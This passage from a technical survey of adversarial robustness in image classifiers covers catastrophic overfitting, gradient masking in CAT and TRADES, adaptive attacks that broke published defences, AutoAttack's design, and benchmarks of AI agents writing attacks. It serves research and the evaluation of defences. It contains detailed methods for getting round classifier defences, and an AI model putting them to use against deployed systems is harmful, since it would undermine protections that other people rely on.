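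*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) includes a benchmark of CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack that supports the remedy. GradAlign scores 47.99%, compared with 43.09% for FGSM training with a random start, whose results varied widely between runs. Plain FGSM training still scores 37.28%, presumably because the benchmark keeps the weights with the best validation accuracy under PGD, which come from before the collapse. PGD training scores 44.33%, or 50.49% with a running average of the weights.

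Pan also recorded the collapse at intervals of 50 to 100 batches and found that the loss of alignment came first. Over 200 to 300 batches, the cosine similarity between the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.79 to 0.32. Accuracy under ten-step PGD then dropped from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy under three-step PGD also rose, to 86%, so an attack with several steps can also miss the collapse if it is weak enough.

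The cause of the collapse is less clear. Tramèr and colleagues' account suggests that training moves toward the degenerate solution because its loss is low. Pan concludes instead that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training does not correct the drift. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout the collapse, so Pan tested points on a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the training attack at each. Along this line, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while accuracy under PGD lost 69% to 77% of its value. Such drift is consistent with weight updates that treat the perturbation as fixed.

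"Hardly registers" may slightly understate the change. Pan's training uses label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class well under 100% probability. With the setting used here, even a perfect network would have a loss of around 1.4, while one that ignores the image has a loss of 2.3. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, a change of 7.5% is roughly a sixth of that range. For plain FGSM training, Pan accepts that the drift has a consistent direction, because it eventually shifts the average too.

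To prevent collapse, Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under ten-step PGD falls more than 8 points below its best. A one-step method that collapsed in two of four runs without these resets did not collapse in any of four runs with them, and it reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are still compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. Monitoring validation accuracy also could not have caught a separate failure, in which one network kept its high PGD accuracy on validation images but lost its robustness on test images.

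### Does raising the radius slowly prevent the collapse?

A slow ramp probably delays the collapse more than it prevents it, although the 2025 and 2026 evidence is indirect. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) used FGSM to adapt pretrained networks to Caltech256, a collection of object photographs. Training was stable at every radius below 12 brightness levels. The collapse began at 12, but the best robust accuracy there was only 3.23 points below that of PGD training. The gap widened from 16 levels upwards.

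A ramp that ends at 16 levels would pass through the safe radii and then stay at an unsafe one, where the network can still reach the degenerate solution. Pan's measurements suggest that this would happen quickly, since the sharpest part of the drop took only 75 batches. A run might finish first, but then the ramp would be working as a form of early stopping.

A ramp's gentle early phase could raise the radius at which training collapses, instead of just postponing the collapse, because the starting weights may well affect which radius is safe. FGSM training was stable at 8 levels when it started from pretrained weights, while Wong and colleagues' plain FGSM training collapsed at that radius from scratch, though the datasets and networks also differed. A direct test would train with one-step attacks and vary only the ramp, but recent work seems to lack one.

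Ngnawé and colleagues tested a ramp that addressed a different problem, networks that were slow to start learning a new task. They found no sign of masking in the cases they checked, where AutoAttack gave results close to those of their usual multi-step attack.

Older results give little support for starting with easier training. Kurakin and colleagues trained on clean images alone for the first 10,000 of about 150,000 updates, and their network still had only 1.5% accuracy under the iterative attack. Delaying adversarial training for longer, up to 40,000 updates, lowered accuracy by as much as 4% even against large one-step perturbations.

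Improving the attack seems more promising than shrinking it. SORA adapts the step size during training to avoid the collapse. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) keeps FGSM but checks for a collapse every 20 batches and switches temporarily to PGD if one has occurred. This is also a kind of hardening schedule, but the attack gets stronger only when the weak one has stopped working. The checks matter because, according to the paper, random starts are not reliable enough for long training runs.

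### Masking with multi-step attacks

Training against multi-step attacks makes gradient masking less likely but doesn't rule it out. The 2018 curriculum produced networks that resisted seven-step attacks but failed against longer ones.

Customized Adversarial Training, which Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *CAT*, introduced, trains against ten-step attacks and gives each image its own radius. The radius starts at zero and grows by a small amount whenever the attack fails to fool the network, up to a maximum of 8/255. The method also smooths the labels, more heavily for larger radii:

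$$\tilde{y}_i = (1 - c\,\varepsilon_i)\,y_i + c\,\varepsilon_i\,u$$

Here εᵢ is the radius for image i, yᵢ puts all the probability on the correct class, and u spreads it randomly over all classes. With c = 10 and εᵢ = 8/255, u has a weight of about 31%.

On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet looked much more robust than the earlier methods it was compared with. Its accuracy was 93.48% on clean images and 73.38% under 20-step PGD, where the best of those methods reached 58.56%. Its accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack was lower, at 61.88%. Cheng and colleagues then added a term based on that attack to the training loss, which raised accuracy under the attack to 71.67%. Accuracy under PGD was then 73.16%, and accuracy on clean images fell to 89.61%.

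Then Sitawarin and colleagues tested the method with AutoAttack:

| Data and radius | Network | Clean | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, ordinary adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ResNet-20 | 86.46% | 21.69% | 45.19% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-34-10 | 89.61% | 34.78% | 49.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20 | 49.29% | 13.13% | 21.93% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-34-10 | 62.84% | 16.82% | 24.54% |
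| MNIST, 0.3 | Small network | 99.46% | 0.00% | 85.47% |

The WideResNet's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 matches the figure for Cheng and colleagues' second version to two decimal places, so this may be the same network. If it is, more than half of its apparent robustness was not real, and its high score under Carlini and Wagner's attack would show only that training had made it resistant to that attack too.

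Cheng and colleagues had checked for masking, but their tests did not reveal the problem. On a smaller network, raising the number of PGD steps from 10 to 500 lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. The WideResNet correctly classified 88.66% of adversarial examples generated on an undefended network, and plots of the loss around an image looked smooth.

Sitawarin and colleagues think label smoothing is the likely cause, and the mathematics suggests one way it could weaken the training attack. The gradient of the loss with respect to the network's class scores is p − ỹ, where p is the network's output probabilities and ỹ is the smoothed label. When the two are equal, the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. The method then counts the failed attack as a success for the network and increases the radius. The same can happen with any schedule that moves on when its own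 attack stops working, including one that waits for high validation accuracy under that attack.

This doesn't explain why the test attacks also failed, since they presumably used the original labels. But Cheng and colleagues' ablation fits the idea that individual radii and label smoothing interact. Neither raised robust accuracy much alone, but together they produced a very large gain.

### Overestimated robustness in TRADES

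Masking also occurs in TRADES, one of the most widely used forms of adversarial training. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, trained the same network with the same settings and changed only the random seed. TRADES minimises this loss:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \text{KL}\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

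KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets how much stability under attack counts. The training attack takes ten steps within a radius of 8/255. On CIFAR-100 with β = 3, two of the runs ended like this:

| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

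Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, tries random changes to the input and uses no gradients. It was far more effective than PGD against the unstable network, even though PGD has access to the network's weights.

Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. At a learning rate of 0.1 on CIFAR-100, the number of unstable runs out of ten was:

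| β | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lower learning rates also helped when β was 3 or more. Instability was much rarer on CIFAR-10, with one unstable run in six at β = 1 and none at β = 3 or 6. The finding therefore casts doubt on TRADES results for datasets with many classes if they were measured only with PGD. It doesn't discredit TRADES results in general or affect scores measured with AutoAttack.

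The instability resembles the one-step failures. In some epochs, the network classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones, even though the TRADES attack doesn't use the correct label. Li and colleagues suspect that the network overfits to the attack's perturbations and settles where following gradients rarely changes its output much. Their plots of the loss around an image are jagged for unstable networks.

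The score that DAT uses to decide when to stop an attack jumped sharply when gradient masking began, while accuracy under PGD barely changed. The score detected masking in this case because a jagged loss surface keeps attacks from converging, but it can still miss masking that flattens the gradient.

Some networks recovered on their own after an unusually large weight update, which gave Li and colleagues the idea for a remedy. When the score passes a threshold, they add random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch, which forces a similarly large update. They also never select weights with a high score as the final network. On the seeds that had been unstable, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.92% to 19.99%, practically the same as in regular runs. Average accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 27.63% to 24.50%, so a researcher comparing the two by PGD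 would have chosen the masked networks over the repaired ones.

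## How should a claim of robustness be tested?

Anyone who claims that a classifier is robust should test it with an adaptive attack, one designed to defeat that particular defence. Standard attacks disprove many false claims, including those about the masked TRADES networks. But some defences have withstood standard attacks and then lost most of their accuracy under an adaptive one.

Athalye and colleagues call an attack adaptive if it is designed after the defender has settled every detail of the defence, uses those details, and is limited only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, someone has to design a new attack. They compare the final attack to a test set, which gives a reliable score only if the developer hasn't used it to improve the model. They also see no merit in merely slowing attacks down, since a model is no more robust if finding an adversarial example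 takes ten seconds instead of one.

### Why success against old attacks proves little

Researchers tuned existing attacks on existing defences, so the same attacks with their usual settings may fail on a new defence that isn't robust at all, as Carlini and colleagues point out in their 2019 guide. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) goes further and argues that, for any attack, it is possible to build a defence that stops it without being robust.

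Suppose a network with ordinary training classifies 95% of clean images correctly, and its owner adds a step that rounds its output scores very finely. The rounding hardly changes the network's answers, so nearly every adversarial example still works. But it makes the scores flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Robust accuracy measured with PGD is then close to 95%. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when computing gradients and succeed as easily as before.

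Adversarial training carries a similar risk because it tunes a model against one attack. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing only with the attack used in training, even if it was the strongest one known. It may no longer be the strongest against a model that has learned to resist it.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference. The papers all claimed that their defences withstood white-box attacks, but none gave a proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

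In these seven defences, the masking came from the design and did not develop during training. Athalye and colleagues found three types. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step, such as rounding, that has no useful slope. Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices while classifying, so each gradient reflects only one draw. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that put the image through a very long chain of computations, where the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control.

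| Defence | Masking | Data | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Image transformations such as compression | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
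| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The inventors of random resizing had dismissed an attack that covers many more of the random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. PixelDefend, which uses an image generator to remove perturbations, had claimed 46% accuracy. Defense-GAN, which works in a similar way, kept 55%, but only because it removes perturbations imperfectly. Athalye and colleagues showed that a perfect version would let some adversarial examples through unchanged.

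Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was the defence that withstood attack, with 47% accuracy at about 8/255. The claims for cascade adversarial training, a method close to hardening in rounds, were also accurate, but they were modest. Its inventors trained one network, generated adversarial examples against it, and added those to the training data of a second network, which also trained on one-step attacks. Their claims were reliable because they had tested the method with a strong attack themselves, but the network was still weak. They reported only 16% accuracy at about 4/255, where Mądry and colleagues' network kept over 70%.

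### Thirteen defences that already had adaptive tests

The share of new defences with an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether these tests were good enough, Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, each built on a different idea, and got around all of them. Twelve of the thirteen research teams replied and confirmed the results.

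These are six of the results on CIFAR-10, at a radius of about 8/255 except for ensemble diversity, where it was about 2.5/255:

| Defence | Idea | Reported accuracy | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Keep only the largest values in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble diversity | Combine networks that rank the wrong classes differently | 48.4% | 0% |
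| Error-correcting codes | Combine networks that each split the classes into two groups | 57% | under 5% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Delete random pixels and reconstruct the image | 50% | 32% |
| Mixup inference | Blend the input with other images | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Train a robust detector for each class | 55% | 37% |

Mixup inference added almost nothing, since the network underneath it scored 42.5% without the blending.

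The original tests failed for fairly ordinary reasons. Some researchers reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others stopped the attack after too few steps, or had it maximise a quantity that could rise without causing a mistake. For example, the original attack on asymmetrical adversarial training raised the highest score among the detectors for wrong classes, but the correct class's score could rise just as much, leaving the answer unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues at first thought this defence would survive, because its developers seemed to have done everything right.

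ME-Net and k-Winners-Take-All are the most relevant to hardening, because both had been combined with adversarial training and made it less effective. The network in ME-Net keeps over 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone, but only 32% with ME-Net added. Tramèr and colleagues think the likely reason is that the training attack was too weak to find the worst adversarial examples for the combined system. A new component can therefore undermine adversarial training by making the training attack less effective.

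Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they tested, but they picked those defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate how often defences fail in general. Most of the thirteen added a new mechanism to the classifier, and plain PGD training was not among them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them. It lists adversarial training among the defences that have withstood such attacks, but notes that the method scales poorly to larger models and still reduces accuracy on clean inputs.

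### The four parts of AutoAttack

Designing a new attack for every model takes expert time, and scores are hard to compare if each team uses its own attacks. Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack (*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, 2020), a set of four attacks that runs with the same settings on every model. Each attack can succeed where another fails.

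The first attack is Auto-PGD with the usual training loss, cross-entropy. Ordinary PGD keeps one step size throughout, and a poorly chosen size makes the attack weak. Auto-PGD starts with steps of twice the radius, halves them when progress stalls, and then continues from the best point it has found.

The second uses the same search with a different loss, because cross-entropy can fail when a network is very confident. If z_i is the network's score for class i and p_i is the resulting probability, the gradient of the cross-entropy is:

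$$\nabla_x \text{CE} = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

As the probability of the correct class approaches 1, the others approach 0, so every term shrinks and the computer may round the whole gradient to zero. Multiplying all the scores by 100 can cause this without changing a single answer. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio, is immune to such rescaling:

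$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Suppose the correct class scores 10 and the other two score 8 and 5. The loss is then −2/5, or −0.4. Multiplying all the scores by 100 gives −200/500, which is still −0.4, but it raises the probability of the correct class from 88% to exactly 1 in the computer's arithmetic. AutoAttack uses a version of this loss that targets one wrong class at a time, and it tries nine of them.

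The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the input that changes the classifier's prediction, rather than for the highest loss within the radius. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients, so it can succeed where gradient masking makes the others fail.

The choice of loss in an attack can greatly change the measured robustness. In Croce and Hein's tests, one CIFAR-10 network classified 81.30% of clean images correctly and 79.67% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, which would make it look highly robust. With a different loss, its accuracy was 41.16%. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one of 49 models from published papers, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

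### Combining attacks image by image

AutoAttack counts an image as correct only if all four attacks fail on it, so the combined score can be lower than the score under any single attack. Suppose one attack leaves 60 of 100 images correctly classified and another leaves 58, but only 49 survive both. The first attack fools 9 images that the second doesn't, so reporting only the stronger attack's result, 58%, would overstate robust accuracy by 9 points.

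Write s(a, x) = 1 if image x survives attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. Then for n images:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \min_a s(a,x) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_x s(a,x)$$

In this example, the left side is 49% and the right side is 58%. The two totals alone don't determine the combined score, which could be anything from 18% to 58%, so a tester needs to record the result for every image.

The gain from combining attacks is often smaller in practice. On one of the models Croce and Hein tested, the two strongest attacks individually reduced accuracy to 29.73% and 29.10%, and all four together reduced it to 26.93%. The paper that introduced the model had reported 66.9%.

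### What a fixed set of attacks misses

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test, not a final one. Tramèr and colleagues found that AutoAttack only partly broke two defences that their own attacks had broken completely. For example, k-Winners-Take-All kept 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack but 0.16% under their attack, although the two teams may have tested slightly different versions of the defence. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to defences that reject suspicious inputs instead of classifying them.

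A more recent defence did well under AutoAttack and then failed. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) gave a network several noisy copies of each image at different resolutions. They combined the predictions of several layers using CrossMax, a rule that limits the influence of any single overconfident layer. Without adversarial training, they reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. This was close to the best adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 and above them on CIFAR-100.

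Fort and Lakshminarayanan also found that when they changed an image to make the network assign it to a particular class, the result looked like that class to a person. Robust networks often have this property, and it suggested that the gradients were working properly.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its official code and attacked 100 test images in each dataset at 8/255:

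| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD, avoiding CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Best combination of adaptive attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The biggest drop on CIFAR-10 came from generating the adversarial examples on a copy of the network without CrossMax, which had been masking the gradients, and then using them on the real one. With only 100 images, these percentages are uncertain by a few points, which is too little to explain a fall from 62% to 11%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's 72% came from a larger model that they didn't release, so no outside researchers have attacked that exact network.

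An existing check would have shown earlier that the attack used in the original evaluation was inadequate. The tester retrains the network's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the same attack. An adequate attack should find an adversarial example every time, but this one succeeded in only 60% of cases.

Attackers also make mistakes. The first version of the re-evaluation had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times larger than the limit, and Fort, the defence's inventor, found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

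Some researchers do try hard to break the defences they study. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an ImageNet photograph before classifying it. They designed several adaptive attacks, including one that replaces the compressor with a trained imitation whose gradients are easier to use. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, methods that produce less realistic reconstructions kept at most about 12% accuracy, while more realistic ones kept up to 21%. They conclude that realism makes attacks harder and that gradient masking isn't the reason. However, their default attack takes only ten steps, so stronger attacks might well narrow the difference.

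### Warning signs of masking

Masking often shows up as a result that should be impossible, in which an attacker with more freedom does worse than one with less.

Black-box attacks shouldn't beat white-box attacks, because someone who has the network's weights can always ignore them and do whatever a black-box attacker does. If the black-box attack works better, the gradients are misleading the white-box attack. In Croce and Hein's tests of k-Winners-Take-All, the black-box Square Attack lowered accuracy to 20.44%. Of the white-box attacks, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered it only to 39.99%, and FAB didn't lower it at all.

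Accuracy should fall to zero when the attack radius is unlimited, because the attacker can then replace the image with one from another class. The only exception is a collapsed network, which gives every image the same answer. At a radius of half the brightness range, the attacker can turn every image the same grey, so accuracy on ten equally common classes shouldn't exceed 10%. The defence based on error-correcting codes still showed nearly 40% accuracy at that radius. Its inventors had presented the same graph as evidence against masking, because accuracy fell quickly at first. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which applies such attacks to voting, one network kept 16% accuracy even when an iterative attack could change every pixel value by the full 255 levels.

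A large fall in accuracy when the attack gets more steps or restarts is also suspicious. An attacker with more steps can always keep the best result from the first few, so extra steps can't hurt, but if they help a lot, the original attack had stopped too soon. The reported score then measures the attacker's patience as much as the network's robustness. The inventors of ensemble diversity had used ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack in stages:

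| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Larger steps | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack added | 5% |
| Several attempts with that attack | 0% |

Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of attack steps to see whether the result changes. They expect most white-box attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255 to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps. A stable result only means that more steps won't strengthen that particular attack. In one evaluation, going beyond 250 steps made no further difference, but accuracy still fell to zero when the evaluators tried other starting points and a different method.

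This sign takes judgement to interpret. Mądry and colleagues' sound network lost a few points of accuracy when the attack took more steps, while Customized Adversarial Training lost even fewer and still failed under AutoAttack. Carlini and colleagues say that passing every check on their list is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation.

### When AI agents write the attacks

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. They had fixed programs like AutoAttack in mind, but an AI agent can read a paper, study the code and try something new. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well agents do this. Each agent receives a defence's description and code, and must write a program that produces adversarial images. Scoring is simple because the testers only run the defence on those images and count its mistakes.

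To choose defences for the first version of the benchmark, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) started with 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 211 that proposed distinct defences and had public code. Most of that code no longer ran, which left 46 papers and 51 working implementations. They included few variants of adversarial training, since an attack on one would probably work on the rest. They added 24 defences from a Google self-study course, whose code is written to be easy to analyse.

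| Agent | Exercise-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models scored almost the same on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences, so tests on tidy code don't reliably show what an agent can do with a real project. Memory of published attacks doesn't seem to explain the successes, because giving an agent the paper describing the attack that broke a defence didn't significantly improve its results. A success isn't always a definitive break, since some implementations may be simplified or poorly tuned.

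These figures are from 2025, when progress was already fast. The best agent in the first version, from March, broke 21% of the real defences. Agents have become much more capable since, so they could probably break well over 37% now.

Weak defences used to survive partly because checking them was tedious. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper re-evaluating defences for every ten that proposed them. Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as attacking them. Agents can now rebuild and attack defences with little human effort, so a defender who hardens a model only against known attacks can no longer assume that nobody will bother to design a new one.

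Defenders can use the same agents to test their own models, but a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness if the agent often fails on breakable defences. Suppose 90 of 100 new defences are breakable and an agent breaks 40% of those. It breaks 36, which leaves 54 breakable defences and 10 sound ones. A defence that survives the agent still has an 84% chance of being breakable, down from 90% before the test. If the agent could break 95% of the breakable ones, that chance would fall to about 31%.

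A defender might also train the model on whatever attack the agent finds. That attack is then known, so only a new attempt to attack the retrained model counts as an adaptive test.

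## Does hardening against one kind of attack protect against another?

Hardening a classifier against one kind of attack protects it well against closely related kinds but little against very different ones. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a CIFAR-10 network against small changes to every pixel value. It classified 71.0% of images correctly under that attack, but only 16.4% when the attacker could make large changes to a few values instead. Training on both kinds at once closes most of this gap. When new kinds of attack appear one after another, a network retrained only on the latest one tends to lose its resistance to the others.

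### Three shapes around an image

An image with only two values can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper. An L-infinity limit caps the change to each value separately, so the attacker can move the point anywhere within a square, whose corners are where both values change by the full amount. An L2 limit gives a circle. An L1 limit caps the sum of all the changes, which gives a diamond whose corners are where the attacker puts the entire change into one value.

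With 3,072 values, these corners are very far apart. For three limits that researchers have used together on CIFAR-10, the attacker's options are:

| Limit | Spread evenly over all values | Concentrated on a few values |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.03 | 7.7 brightness levels each | Still 7.7 levels each |
| L2, 0.5 | 2.3 levels each | One value by 128 levels |
| L1, 12 | 1 level each | 12 values by the full 255 levels |

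L-infinity training changes each pixel value by at most about 8 levels, so the network can still rely heavily on a few values. An L1 attacker can change 12 of those values from black to full brightness.

Rotations and colour shifts fall outside all three shapes. A person would still see a ship in a photograph that has been turned by a few degrees, or in one where the colour of the sea has changed slightly. But the rotation can change hundreds of values along the border between dark hull and bright sky by 200 levels each, and the colour change shifts thousands of values together, easily by more than 8 levels.

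### A case where no classifier can resist both

Tramèr and Boneh proved that on some tasks, a classifier must give up some of one kind of robustness to gain another. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with a fixed probability, say 95%, and d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

Take d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature is almost useless, but for y = +1 their sum averages 300 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the correct label 99.9% of the time. Now let the attacker either change every feature by up to 2η = 0.06 or make changes that add up to at most 2:

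| The classifier uses | No attack | L-infinity, 0.06 | L1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| The sum of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The L-infinity attack shifts the sum by 600 but barely moves the strong feature, while the L1 attack flips the strong feature and shifts the sum by only 2.

Combining the weak and strong features doesn't protect a classifier against both attacks. The L-infinity attack changes the weak features of an example labelled +1 to resemble those of a −1 example, and leaves the strong feature unchanged. The L1 attack flips the strong feature of an example labelled −1, which produces exactly the same distribution of inputs. The classifier can't distinguish the two cases, so any answer it gives is wrong for one of them. Its average error over both attacks is therefore at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

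Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar, slightly weaker result for L-infinity changes and rotations, since a rotation can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. They note that the distributions in their proofs are much simpler than real data. Photographs may well contain features that survive both attacks, so the size of the trade-off on real images has to be measured by experiment.

### Training on the average or on the worst attack

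With n kinds of attack and a set Sᵢ of permitted changes for each, the defender can minimise either of two losses:

$$\text{average: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta\in S_i} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \qquad\qquad \text{worst: } \max_{i}\,\max_{\delta\in S_i} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Average training uses an adversarial example from every attack. Worst-case training runs all the attacks on each image and keeps only the example with the highest loss.

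The two can favour different models. Suppose that on 100 images, two models make these errors:

| Model | Errors under attack 1 | Errors under attack 2 | Average | Images that either attack spoils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50, including the same 10 | 30 | 50 |
| B | 35 | The same 35 | 35 | 35 |

Model A has the better average, but an attacker who can choose the attack for each image can make it misclassify 50 images, compared with only 35 for model B. For security, the last column matters more than the average.

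Tramèr and Boneh tried both kinds of training on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity radius of 4/255 and an L1 radius of 7.84, enough to take about eight values from black to full brightness:

| Training attack | Clean | L-infinity | L1 | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, average | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
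| Both, worst | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

L1 training gave considerable protection against L-infinity changes, but L-infinity training gave little against L1. Without a trade-off, one network could match the 71.0% and 66.2% accuracy of networks each trained against one attack, and its accuracy under either attack could reach 66.2%. Worst-case training fell about five points short of the 66.2%.

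Training on both L-infinity changes and rotations gave about 65% accuracy under either attack, compared with 8.7% for L-infinity training alone. But an attacker can also mix the two, for example by using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted pixel change. Such mixtures lowered the worst-case network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%, so it was less robust to the combination than to either attack alone.

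On MNIST, gradient masking made the problem worse. Most pixels in these images are black, and L-infinity training taught the network to ignore any value below a threshold. An L1 attack can push a few pixels over the threshold, but PGD doesn't find this attack because the gradient is zero below the threshold. Networks trained on L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks together also learned to ignore small values. They looked robust to gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks, but they classified only about half the images correctly once Tramèr and Boneh added attacks that don't use gradients.

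### Combining the norms in a single attack

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, merged the attacks instead of running each separately. Their method, multi steepest descent, decides at every step which norm to use:

$$\delta_p = \Pi_p\big(\delta^{t} + v_p(\delta^{t})\big), \qquad \delta^{t+1} = \text{the } \delta_p \text{ with the highest loss}$$

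Here v_p is the step that raises the loss fastest under norm p, and Π_p brings the result back within that norm's limit. The attack can begin by changing every value slightly and later switch to a few large changes. All the candidate steps use the same gradient, so each extra norm adds only one more loss calculation.

With a ResNet-18 and the limits in the table of brightness levels, they report for CIFAR-10:

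| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| Worst of three | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Average of three | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Oddly, worst-case training did worse than average training in the worst case. On MNIST it did better, with 42.1% against 34.9%, but multi steepest descent again came first with 58.4%. Maini and colleagues conclude that the two simpler methods settle into poor compromises that vary with the dataset and are hard to tune. The lead of multi steepest descent also varied, and at Tramèr and Boneh's smaller radii it was about two points ahead of their worst-case network (63.2% against 61.1%).

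*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes later methods that pick an attack at random for each update, favour the attack the network currently resists least, or combine the gradients from all the attacks. But it still lists trade-offs between types of robustness as one reason networks trained from scratch often struggle to resist every attack.

### Attacks left out of training

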